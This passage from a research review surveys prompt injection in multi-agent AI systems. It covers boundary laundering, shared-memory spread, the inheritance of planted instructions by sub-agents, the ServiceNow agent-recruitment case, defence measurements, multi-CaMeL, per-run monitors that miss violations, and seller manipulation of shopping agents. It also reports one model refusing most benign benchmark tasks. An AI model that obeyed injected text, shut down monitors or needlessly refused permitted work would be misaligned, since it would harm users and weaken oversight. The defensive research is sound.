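Claude Sonnet 4 did worse in a variant without the email agent, where the attacker wanted the numbers copied into the public table. It complied about once in every 78 to 500 questions. Naik and colleagues suggest that the model's training may have made it wary of suspicious emails in particular, though they call this only a hypothesis.

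In tests that mixed models, with Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles, an attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had paraphrased the planted text in a way that hid its purpose, so nothing obviously suspicious reached Sonnet 4. With the roles reversed, no attack succeeded in four of the six test conditions. A strong orchestrator therefore gives little protection if a weaker model reads the data first. The result is also evidence against relying on summaries to make an injection harmless by removing its persuasive wording, since here the rewording helped the attacker.

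Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt this system with CaMeL running inside each agent. The attack failed in all five of their trials because text planted in the public table couldn't add a query to the database agent's plan. Five trials are very few, and protecting each agent separately still allows boundary laundering, in which one agent passes on untrusted data and the next treats it as a trusted instruction.

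### Shared memory

If all the agents read the same memory, planted text can spread without passing through the orchestrator. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of AutoGen's group chat, where every participant sees the whole message history. Text that enters through one agent then reaches all the others without any agent forwarding it.

Software that chooses which memories an agent sees can also help injected text spread. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in pairs and kept their own memories. A language model rated each memory's importance, and the rating affected which memories an agent recalled. Planted text spread to the whole town when it could influence this rating, but disappeared after about three turns when it couldn't. The rating model read untrusted data, and nothing limited how that data could affect the rating.

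Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, studied what happens once shared memory is compromised. In their pipeline, one agent researched a task, a second reviewed it and a third carried it out. They replaced the reviewer with a routine that always wrote a forged approval into the shared record. With no further checks in place, the third agent carried out every unsafe task. This result was almost inevitable because the test removed the only model that might have objected, but it shows that the third agent had no protection of its own.

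When the forged approval instead arrived in a document and a working reviewer read it, the reviewer approved none of the unsafe tasks. However, the forgery also caused it to reject about half of the legitimate ones, which could be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the work.

An agent may also have access to more memory than its developer realizes. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that a starter toolkit for Amazon's AgentCore let every agent read and alter the memories of all the other agents in the account. Amazon now warns customers not to use those default permissions in production.

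### What a new sub-agent inherits

Some agents create sub-agents while they work. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines what those sub-agents receive from their parents. In OpenClaw, a sub-agent that keeps a conversation going starts with a copy of its parent's whole context, including the chat history and tool settings. Any injected text already in the parent's memory therefore reaches the child, and any sub-agents the child creates in the same way, whatever their jobs.

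In a harmless demonstration, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. Nobody gave the sub-agent the popcorn rule, but it followed the rule anyway. The test shows that a sub-agent can inherit instructions, but it doesn't measure how easily an outsider could plant one, because the researchers planted the rule themselves.

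Three other defaults add to the problem:

- A sub-agent gets nearly all of OpenClaw's tools, including the command shell, so the joke teller could have run programs.
- The child's memory is a copy. If the user or the parent later discovers the planted text and removes it, the child still has it.
- One sub-agent can shut down another. In the test, an agent that reported the price of Bitcoin stopped a second agent that tracked it. The second agent could as easily have been a safety monitor.

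Cai, Zhang and Hei reproduced these problems with five other models and attribute them to the framework. If they are right, changing the model would not fix them. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each sub-agent with a prompt written for its role, so the sub-agent inherits only what its parent includes. Neither framework enforces a list of permitted tools for each role.

The paper proposes a separate fix for each weakness. A registry would set a sub-agent's tools and powers when the parent creates it, and a parent couldn't grant anything it lacked. A filter would pass on only the parts of the parent's memory that the child needed for its role. A shared log would record information that the parent had withdrawn or changed, and the child would check the log before acting. The paper doesn't measure how well these designs work. The filter needs correct labels on every part of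 the memory, a problem the researchers leave for later.

### A case in a commercial product

Now Assist adds AI agents to ServiceNow's software, which companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. The security company AppOmni found that one of these agents could recruit another to carry out an attacker's request (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, set up a ServiceNow user who could create tickets but not read other people's, and planted text in a new ticket. When an administrator later used an agent that sorts tickets, the agent read the planted text and brought in a second agent, which could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's own ticket. In other tests, agents gave a malicious user administrator rights or emailed the contents of records to outsiders. ServiceNow's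 protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

Several defaults made this possible. Now Assist grouped agents deployed in the same place into one team and made them discoverable to each other. The agents also acted with the rights of the person who started the task, here an administrator, rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket. The same weakness let Naik and colleagues' attack get past the access rules.

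ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk. AppOmni recommends requiring a person's approval for powerful tools and putting agents in small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't call one that changes records. It also recommends its own monitoring product. Costello carried out the attack as a test, and neither account mentions a real victim.

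Defaults mattered in Amazon's Bedrock as well. In Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, a malicious user of a demonstration app got the orchestrator to pass a request to a sub-agent, which filed a fraudulent refund ticket. The researchers had left Bedrock's injection filter off. Turning it on stopped all their attacks, though they don't report trying to adapt the attacks to get past it.

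### What four defences contributed

Several of these studies recommend filters or narrower permissions without measuring them separately. Paul and Nandy (2026) measured them separately in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and identified 14 attack routes in four groups: user input, tool results, messages between agents, and manipulation of the orchestrator. For each route, they wrote 50 attack texts, tried them on three models and kept the highest success rate. In every test, the agents' prompts included an instruction to reject unauthorized requests.

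| Defence added | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitizing | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Narrower permissions | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that overall success fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the bottom row by the number of routes in each group gives about 3.2%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the reduction is large either way. The defences added about 225 milliseconds to a task that took 4.8 seconds.

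**Message signing** attaches a cryptographic signature to each message, along with a record of the agents that contributed to it. Agents set aside unsigned messages. Signing had by far the largest effect on messages between agents, which is a little surprising because an agent that has followed an injection can still sign its own messages, so a signature should mainly stop messages forged by someone else. Safin and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the attacker holds the signing key, and found that signatures alone gave no protection. A signature can prove who sent a request but not that anyone should carry it out. In their pipeline, a separate list of permitted actions stopped every unsafe task. The researchers wrote that list themselves, and it happened to match the correct answer for all 60 test tasks, but a company's own list may not be as accurate.

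Sanitizing puts a filter at each agent's boundary. The filter checks each message's format and length, and uses a small model to detect instructions. It worked best on tool results. It made no difference to messages between agents, perhaps because those normally contain instructions and the filter can't distinguish legitimate ones from injected ones.

Filters can also have side effects. Safin and colleagues added one that removed forged approvals before they reached their reviewer. The reviewer's wrongful rejections fell from 49% to 7%, but it also began to approve a few unsafe tasks (4.2%), apparently because the forgeries had been prompting it to reject tasks. The list of permitted actions caught the unsafe tasks it approved.

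Narrower permissions give each agent only the tools its role needs. The software that handles tool calls enforces these limits, so an agent can't bypass them with anything it writes, and in the tests no agent used a tool outside its role. Many attacks still succeeded by misusing tools the agent was supposed to have.

**Anomaly detection** compares the traffic between agents with the pattern the designers expect and flags unusual recipients or message sequences. It was the most effective defence for the orchestrator. Attacks that follow the normal sequence, such as a false result in an expected reply, are harder to detect this way.

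The 4.2% rate is an average over a fixed set of attack texts. Paul and Nandy refined their texts against the agents' prompts, but they acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defences may do better, as adaptive attackers did against most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) were also old by 2026, so the rates for current models may be higher or lower. An attacker who can keep trying also has a better chance of success than the rate for one attempt.

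## Does protecting each agent protect the whole pipeline?

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested putting CaMeL inside each agent and found that this does not protect the whole pipeline because of boundary laundering, in which untrusted data from one agent reaches the next agent's planner as a trusted instruction. A slightly earlier blog post from the security company Trail of Bits, *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), uses the same metaphor, describing agents as "confused deputies laundering malicious data from other agents".

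### A tree of agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues study agents arranged in a tree, where each agent below the top has exactly one parent. The user talks only to the top agent. Every agent has its own tools and can also call its children, the agents directly below it, as if they were tools. A child treats its parent as its user, and the parent receives the child's answer as it would a tool result.

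A single agent has control-flow integrity if it can't deviate from a plan determined by its user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the descriptions of its tools. The same definition applies to a whole system, but the system's only user is the person at the top, whereas a child agent's user is its parent agent. A child can therefore meet the single-agent definition by following its parent's message exactly, even if an attacker wrote part of that message.

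### Where data becomes an instruction

The researchers' example has an orchestrator, a database agent, and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. All three run CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both planner and reader. The user wants a summary of all the job applicants' details to go to Julie on Slack. The database contains a planted request to email the details to an outside address. With simplified names, the orchestrator's program looks like this:

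```
1  details = database_agent("Get the job applicants' details")
2  summary = ask_reader("Summarize these details", details)
3  notification_agent("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

On line 1, the database agent's planner writes a short program that runs one query. The results, including the planted request, go back to the orchestrator as a stored value that neither agent's planner reads.

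On line 2, the orchestrator's reader summarizes the results. The summary still contains the planted request, but it is also a stored value that the planner doesn't read.

The protection fails on line 3, where the program joins the summary to the orchestrator's own words and sends the combined text to the notification agent. That agent treats the text as its user's request, so its planner reads all of it. Without the attack, this planner wrote a program with one action, the Slack message to Julie, but with the attack it added an email to the outside address.

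The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs in both cases, and the notification agent's planner turned its user's request into a program, as a CaMeL planner is meant to. A fixed list of approved recipients would have stopped the email, but a policy based on where the address came from probably would not have, because the notification agent received the address as part of a trusted request.

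### The proof

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result. Take any tree with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data. The system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property. The proof makes two assumptions about the requests that agents can handle:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
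- For any agent, any two of its tools X and Y, and any input to X, some request makes the agent call X with that input and then call Y with an input that depends on X's result. Child agents count as tools here, and X and Y can be the same.

Let T be the tool that returns untrusted data, and let R be an agent that has T. Since the tree has at least two agents, R has a child or a parent.

**If R has a child**, then by the second assumption some request makes R call T and then send the child a message that depends on the result. The child treats this message as its user's instruction, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

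**If R has a parent**, then by the first assumption some message q makes R call T and return the result. By the second assumption, applied to the parent with R as both X and Y, some request makes the parent send q to R and then send R another message that depends on R's answer. R's plan for that second message therefore depends on untrusted data.

The second assumption also covers the case where R is several levels below the user. It implies that for any message to a child, some request makes the parent send it. Applying this at each level from R to the top of the tree gives a request that the user could type.

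### How much the proof shows

One request that breaks the guarantee is enough for the proof, so the proof doesn't show that most requests break it or that anyone would make that request. The proof also defines a plan as compromised if it depends on untrusted data, even when nobody has attacked. For example, if an orchestrator looks up a restaurant and tells a booking agent to reserve a table there, the guarantee fails because the booking agent's plan depends on the search results.

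The result depends mostly on the second assumption, and a designer can avoid the result by building a system that doesn't satisfy that assumption. An orchestrator that shows each sub-agent's answer to the user and never passes it to another agent is safe from boundary laundering. But most orchestrators are built to combine the work of several agents, so they need to pass results from one agent to another.

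Protecting each agent can still stop attacks that need to take over a particular one. It stopped the database attack that Naik and colleagues designed in all five trials, and the protected system also answered every harmless question correctly. Five failures are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 45%. Stronger evidence is that the attack failed because planted text couldn't add a query to the database agent's plan.

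The job applicants' details were easier to steal because the user had asked the database agent to fetch them. The attacker only needed to get a later agent to send the details to one more address, without changing the database agent's plan.

### Separating the message from the data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which splits every call between agents into two parts. The message is an instruction in ordinary language, which the child's planner reads, and the variables are opaque to that planner. Line 3 of the orchestrator's program becomes:

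```
3  notification_agent(
       message   = "Send the attached summary to Julie on Slack",
       variables = {"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planner now writes a program that fetches `summary` by name and passes it to the Slack tool. The planted request is still inside the summary that Julie receives, but no planner reads it.

The orchestrator's planner has instructions to put anything that came from a tool in the variables, but a planner might ignore them. The interpreter therefore enforces two rules:

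- The message can't depend on the output of any tool. This includes tools that no outsider could have influenced, so even a date from the user's own calendar has to go in the variables.
- Values in the variables keep their labels when they move from one agent to another.

The rule about messages is enough to give the whole tree control-flow integrity. The top agent's planner reads only the user's request and other trusted information, so its plan is trusted. No message in that plan depends on a tool's output, so each child's plan is trusted too, and the same reasoning applies at every level below. Replacing each call to a child with the child's plan produces one large plan determined by the user's request. Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's existing branches runs (branch steering).

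The rule about labels lets the notification agent's interpreter identify an address as coming from the database, so a policy can block the email for that reason.

Both rules depend on the interpreter tracking values correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies when untrusted data determines whether a branch runs, and Multi-CaMeL inherits this problem because it is built on that interpreter. The practical risk is probably small, because such a branch usually selects between pieces of text that the planner wrote. Multi-CaMeL avoids the leak in CaMeL's retry loop by not retrying failed runs.

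Garby and colleagues also reported that CaMeL treats a longer text as trusted after a program inserts an untrusted value into it. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't discuss this problem, although line 3 of the original program inserts a value in this way. Their tests suggest that the new rule catches at least the simple cases.

### Attacks on MultiAgentDojo

To test multi-CaMeL, the researchers adapted AgentDojo into a multi-agent benchmark called MultiAgentDojo. It keeps AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals but divides each suite's tools among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. The workspace suite, for example, has separate agents for email, the calendar and files.

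Dividing the tools did not make the ordinary tasks noticeably harder. Averaging the published scores for the five models gives about 68% on both versions. (The paper's own averages are 71.0% and 71.7%, which don't match its scores for each model.)

Each model faced 949 attack cases in each of three settings:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
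| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro account for nearly all of the 12.9% average. With CaMeL in each agent, about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded, all by boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped those too. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, so the true success rate for each model on attacks like these is probably below 0.4%.

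These figures may understate how often boundary laundering happens in practice. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the benchmark's weaker attacks, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests. The same warning applies to the 0.2%, because an attacker who knew that a system passed one agent's results to another in ordinary text could tailor an attack to exploit that. A protected team also fails at many tasks, and a run that stops early has less chance to pass the attacker's text to another agent.

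One pair of runs shows how laundering happened in the benchmark and why a good score can be misleading. The user asked the system to look at two people's websites and send those people feedback. The websites contained an injection. With CaMeL in each agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's orchestrator pasted the text of each website into its message to the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to a third person.

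With multi-CaMeL, the Slack agent's planner didn't see the websites' text, and a different injection failed. The paper presents this run as a completed task, but the user didn't get what they asked for. The orchestrator's planner wrote the feedback before anything opened the websites, so its praise for the "clean design" of one site and the posts on the other wasn't based on either site.

### What the protection costs

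The researchers measured utility on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four sub-agents answer questions about industrial equipment such as chillers. They left out 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the data those tasks needed didn't exist. The shares of tasks completed without attacks were:

| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL in each agent | AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL in each agent | MultiAgentDojo, multi-CaMeL |
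|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Most of the loss comes from running CaMeL at all. On AssetOpsBench, the average loss was 21.6 percentage points with CaMeL in each agent, and multi-CaMeL added another 3.2. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the added loss modest and note that the 95% confidence intervals overlap for every model. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. On MultiAgentDojo, the added loss averaged almost 9 points, which is a lot to give up to stop the last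 0.2% of attacks if the benchmark's attacks are typical.

Stronger models generally lost less performance when protected. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed about three-quarters as many MultiAgentDojo tasks as it did without protection, while GPT-4.1 completed fewer than a third as many. There were exceptions, such as AssetOpsBench, where Fable 5 lost 20 points and GPT-5.5 lost only 8.

Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks even with no attack present. The researchers suspect that it recognized the benchmark as a test of prompt injection and became cautious. Fable 5 completed 67 tasks without CaMeL, so the 52 probably include every task it refused in at least one setting. On the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% in both protected settings. This suggests that protection slightly reduces task completion for the strongest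 models, but 45 tasks are too few to measure the reduction precisely.

Small models have trouble with CaMeL even when they work alone. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of cases. CapLite works without asking the model to write a program. Before reading any tool result, it fixes the list of state-changing actions, and it permits such an action only if the user's request states every argument that determines whom or what the action affects. No attack succeeded in 13,935 AgentDojo runs. CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 27.2% for CaMeL, and used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL did.

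Some failures were specific to teams of agents. On AssetOpsBench, a sub-agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a different machine or period. The orchestrator had written its program before the answer arrived, and the program used the wrong data without detecting the mismatch. An ordinary orchestrator would have read the answer and had a chance to catch the mistake.

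All these tests ran without security policies. They showed that control-flow integrity in each agent doesn't guarantee it for the team, but they didn't cover attacks that work through the arguments of permitted actions. The utility figures also exclude the loss of utility from enforcing policies, which was large when Garby and colleagues tested single-agent CaMeL.

### Systems that aren't trees

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only trees of agents, where every message is a call from a parent or an answer to one. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect it could extend to systems where an agent has several parents but no chain of calls leads back to its start. Each new parent could start a fresh session with the agent. If the agent kept its history between sessions, text from one parent's task could influence its plan for another's.

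Other arrangements are harder to protect. Agents may message each other directly, leave messages in a queue, or pass information around in a loop. These systems may have no top agent whose user is the source of all trusted instructions, and no clear point at which an interpreter could check a message. The researchers suggest the principle that information in such systems should never become more trusted just because it has moved to another agent, but they leave the proof for future work.

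Shared memory is a common example. If agents read it through a tool, CaMeL would presumably treat what they read as a tool result and hide it from their planners. That protection is lost if the software puts the memory directly into a planner's context window, as OpenClaw does with its configuration files. Safin and colleagues, whose pipeline relied on shared memory, protected the final action instead, adding a sandbox to their signatures and list of permitted actions.

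Research on teams whose members change is also scarce. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 44 that mainly evaluate attacks or defences, 42 used a set of agents fixed from the start, and the other two let agents create a limited number of new ones. The survey also found much less work on recovery than on prevention. Stopping an attack from spreading does not remove the text it has already left in memories and files, or revoke permissions that agents have already passed on.

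### Policies that no single check can enforce

Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that once labels travel with the data, a policy can cover the whole system if each agent enforces it on its own tool calls. This approach works for policies about individual calls, such as who may receive a file. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that it can't enforce some other policies, even with only one agent.

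In their example, a user lets a scheduling assistant share when they are free or busy, but not why. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday when the user's Monday appointment is a team meeting, and Wednesday when it is a confidential job interview. The user is free on both days in either case, so each offer is acceptable. But the choice between them depends on why the user is busy, so someone who sees enough offers could learn something about that reason.

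The policy that forbids this compares two runs, t and t′. Let low(t) be the task and other non-sensitive inputs, hi(t) the sensitive information the agent can read, and D the part of it that the agent may use. Let α(obs(t)) be the relevant part of what the agent discloses. The policy is:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

A single run always satisfies this, since it can only be compared with itself. A monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it misses every violation, however capable it is. A monitor could catch violations by blocking every disclosure after the agent reads the calendar, but then the assistant couldn't schedule anything.

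In a test case by Pandey and colleagues, nine language models acting as monitors approved nearly every action when they reviewed the actions one at a time, but flagged the problem when they reviewed both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails the researchers surveyed compares runs.

Checking other policies requires seeing the whole run, but not several runs. For example, a user may consent to each disclosure separately but not to all of them combined. An agent broke a policy of this kind in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, while one that tracked earlier disclosures stopped all the violations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of failure tested, which suggests that a well-behaved model may avoid these problems but doesn't guarantee it.

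### Other ways to protect the boundary

Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem across the defences they surveyed, writing that "local protection does not imply path closure". Blocking one route to a harmful action doesn't help if the attacker can take another. Several designs therefore try to control what happens between agents.

Some defenses, such as ControlValve (October 2025), restrict which agents can call which others while the system is running. These limits can stop a call that the task doesn't need, such as when text on a web page makes an orchestrator start a coding agent. They wouldn't have protected the job applicants' details on their own, because the task required the orchestrator to call the notification agent. The system would also have had to limit what the notification agent did next.

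*DelegateGuard* (2026) limits permissions by the purpose of the task. A program outside the model checks every upload, email, memory write and new sub-agent against that purpose, and an agent can pass on only a narrower version of its own permissions. The paper proves that narrowing permissions alone can't stop every attack, so the system also needs controls on content.

*SafeFlow* (2026) tracks untrusted data across agents by building a graph of the data's path from its source to a sensitive action. The approach is similar to multi-CaMeL, which tracks data with ordinary software, but SafeFlow uses a language model to identify what the user wants and to reconstruct the context. Fixed rules make the final decision, but because the language model's output can vary, the same task can produce a different graph, and a different decision, from one run to the next.

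The signatures that Paul and Nandy tested let the receiving agent check where a message came from, but the message still mixes instructions and data in one piece of text.

### Firewalls for agents that negotiate

Multi-CaMeL assumes that one organization controls the whole tree. But an assistant that books travel has to talk to agents run by hotels and airlines, which may try to deceive it. It also can't plan the whole conversation in advance, because its next question depends on their answers. Abdelnabi and Gomaa place two firewalls around such an assistant.

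**The incoming firewall** turns each message from an outside agent into a typed handoff, with fields such as price per night and room type. A language model fills in the fields, and ordinary code deletes anything the rules don't allow. Names can't come from a preset list, so the code replaces each with a label such as `hotel_3` and puts the real name back when the assistant replies. An attacker who takes over the language model still has to get past the code.

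The outgoing firewall reduces the detail in the user's personal data before the assistant receives it. A home address becomes a region, and an exact age becomes "adult". The firewall doesn't receive the outside agent's messages or the assistant's query, so neither can influence what it reveals.

The researchers tested this on 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. In privacy attacks, the outside agent tried to extract personal information. In security attacks, it tried to make the assistant act against the user's wishes. For GPT-5 on the travel tasks, the attack success rates were:

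| Protection | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Outgoing firewall only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Incoming firewall only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. Across all three areas, the two firewalls reduced GPT-5's rates from 84.7% to 10.2% for privacy attacks and from 60.4% to 3.4% for security attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked information in 16.8% of privacy attacks, down from 72.9%.

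The assistants completed about as much of their tasks as before, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed more. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered slightly less of what the user needed on the travel tasks. Abdelnabi and Gomaa suggest that the firewalls remove distractions. This is a much better result than multi-CaMeL's, but the tasks are better suited to the method. Most information about a hotel room fits into fields for prices, dates and categories. The researchers expect the method to work less well for writing code or solving open-ended problems, where more of the information would be free text.

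Most of the remaining privacy failures came from rules that allowed too much detail, such as an exact sum where a range would have been enough. About three-quarters of the remaining security failures were sales tactics that fit within the permitted fields, such as offering an insurance add-on the user didn't need. The firewalls also rely on the user's own files being free of injections.

This design protects one conversation between an assistant and an outside service. If the assistant deals with a travel agent, an insurer and a clinic at the same time, each might learn a harmless fact that becomes revealing when combined with what the others learned. Abdelnabi and Gomaa leave that problem open.

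### Chains of typed handoffs

A longer pipeline could also use typed handoffs at every boundary, so that each decider received only numbers, true/false values and preset choices from the one before it. No one appears to have published a test of such a chain. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent comes closest. It restricts both the reader's handoff and the judge's choice of a plan, but it passes the plans in ordinary language. With protection, the agent made about a third fewer repairs, and it is unknown whether each further typed handoff would cause a similar loss.

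## Manipulating choices without injecting an instruction

Peters-Gill and colleagues designed multi-CaMeL to keep untrusted text away from every planner in a tree of agents, but that text can still affect which branch of a plan runs. An attacker who can't give an agent a new task may therefore still be able to make it do its assigned task badly.

Suppose a user asks an agent to choose a good laptop battery, order it, and pay the seller once it arrives. An attacker could interfere in three ways without planting any instruction:

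- Fake reviews could persuade the agent to choose a worse battery. These are false facts that sway a choice.
- A web page could wrongly show the parcel as delivered, so that the agent pays too early. This is branch steering, in which a false observation selects a harmful path that the plan already contained.
- An invoice could contain the attacker's account number, so that the agent pays the wrong person. Here the attacker alters an argument of a permitted action.

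All three preserve control-flow integrity, because choosing, ordering and paying are all in the plan. The early payment and the wrong account number violate data-flow integrity, which requires outcomes to stay within what the user authorized even when untrusted data influences them. The worse battery may not violate data-flow integrity, because the user let the agent choose and authorized it to buy any battery within the budget, including a poor one.

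### False facts in a valid answer

Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their typed handoffs don't prevent misinformation or deception. An attacker could get the reader to fill a handoff with irrelevant information that misleads the decider.

In their shopping agent, the median review score protects the decider from a single fake review but not from many. If a product has nine honest reviews that score 4 and the seller adds ten that score 10, the median rises from 4 to 10. The decider also receives a review count of 19 instead of nine, which makes the score look more reliable. The reader has worked correctly, and every value has the right type.

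Systems that only check actions have the same gap. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that these systems do nothing about a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary. The harm occurs when a person acts on the summary.

### What sways a shopping agent

Several experiments have measured how easily sellers can influence shopping agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market where assistants acting for customers search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for an order. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake credentials, invented claims of popularity or frightening claims about competitors. Others contained prompt injections.

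Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant, though a strong injection had some effect on Gemini. Injections often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models to the dishonest business. Fake credentials and popularity claims also brought it more payments, especially from the small models.

Every model, including the better ones, also strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first. When three businesses made offers, the models chose the first one between 60% and 100% of the time. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1, which, when hiring contractors, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. A business could exploit this bias just by replying quickly, so filtering the text wouldn't help. It might help to use software that holds all the offers and delivers them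 together in random order.

Customers also did worse when the market showed their assistants more options. Increasing the search results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the extra conversations brought in more poor offers early on. If so, an attacker might gain from flooding a market with listings.

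In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how individual features of a listing affect an agent's choice. Their simulator, ACES, shows an agent eight products in two rows of four and asks it to buy one. They used real listings from eight product categories and generated 500 variations for each category, randomly changing the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and review counts. Because the changes were random, differences in the agents' choices must have come from them and not from the products' quality.

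They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability of choosing product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

Uⱼ is a score that adds up the effects of the product's features. A feature that adds β to the score multiplies the odds of choosing the product by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the store added 1.06, which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises its chance to about 24%. The estimates for such a product were:

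| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Favouring a highly rated or recommended product is sensible if the ratings and badges are honest, but favouring a position on the page is harder to justify. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row increased the chance that Claude Sonnet 4 would select it about fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain list of data instead of a picture of the page.

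Sellers may not need to lie to influence a buying agent. Allouah and colleagues had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, and told it not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but about a quarter produced large gains, including one of 23.6 points.

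### Putting a price on persuasion

Counting how often a sales claim wins can hide how strong it is, because two claims that both win almost every time look the same. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, therefore measured how much more an agent would pay for a product with the claim. They showed it two equivalent products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent chooses the product at a price premium of g, the sentence is worth

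PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

This is the smallest premium at which the product loses its advantage. The researchers varied which product had the sentence and which came first, so neither the choice of product nor the order could explain the result.

Across 113,472 trials with seven models, six of the claims and framings won at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. They were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the product's price, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 product. As Buecheler and colleagues note, this doesn't prove that the agents were irrational, since a product's popularity can be real evidence of its quality. But a seller who makes up the popularity gets the same advantage.

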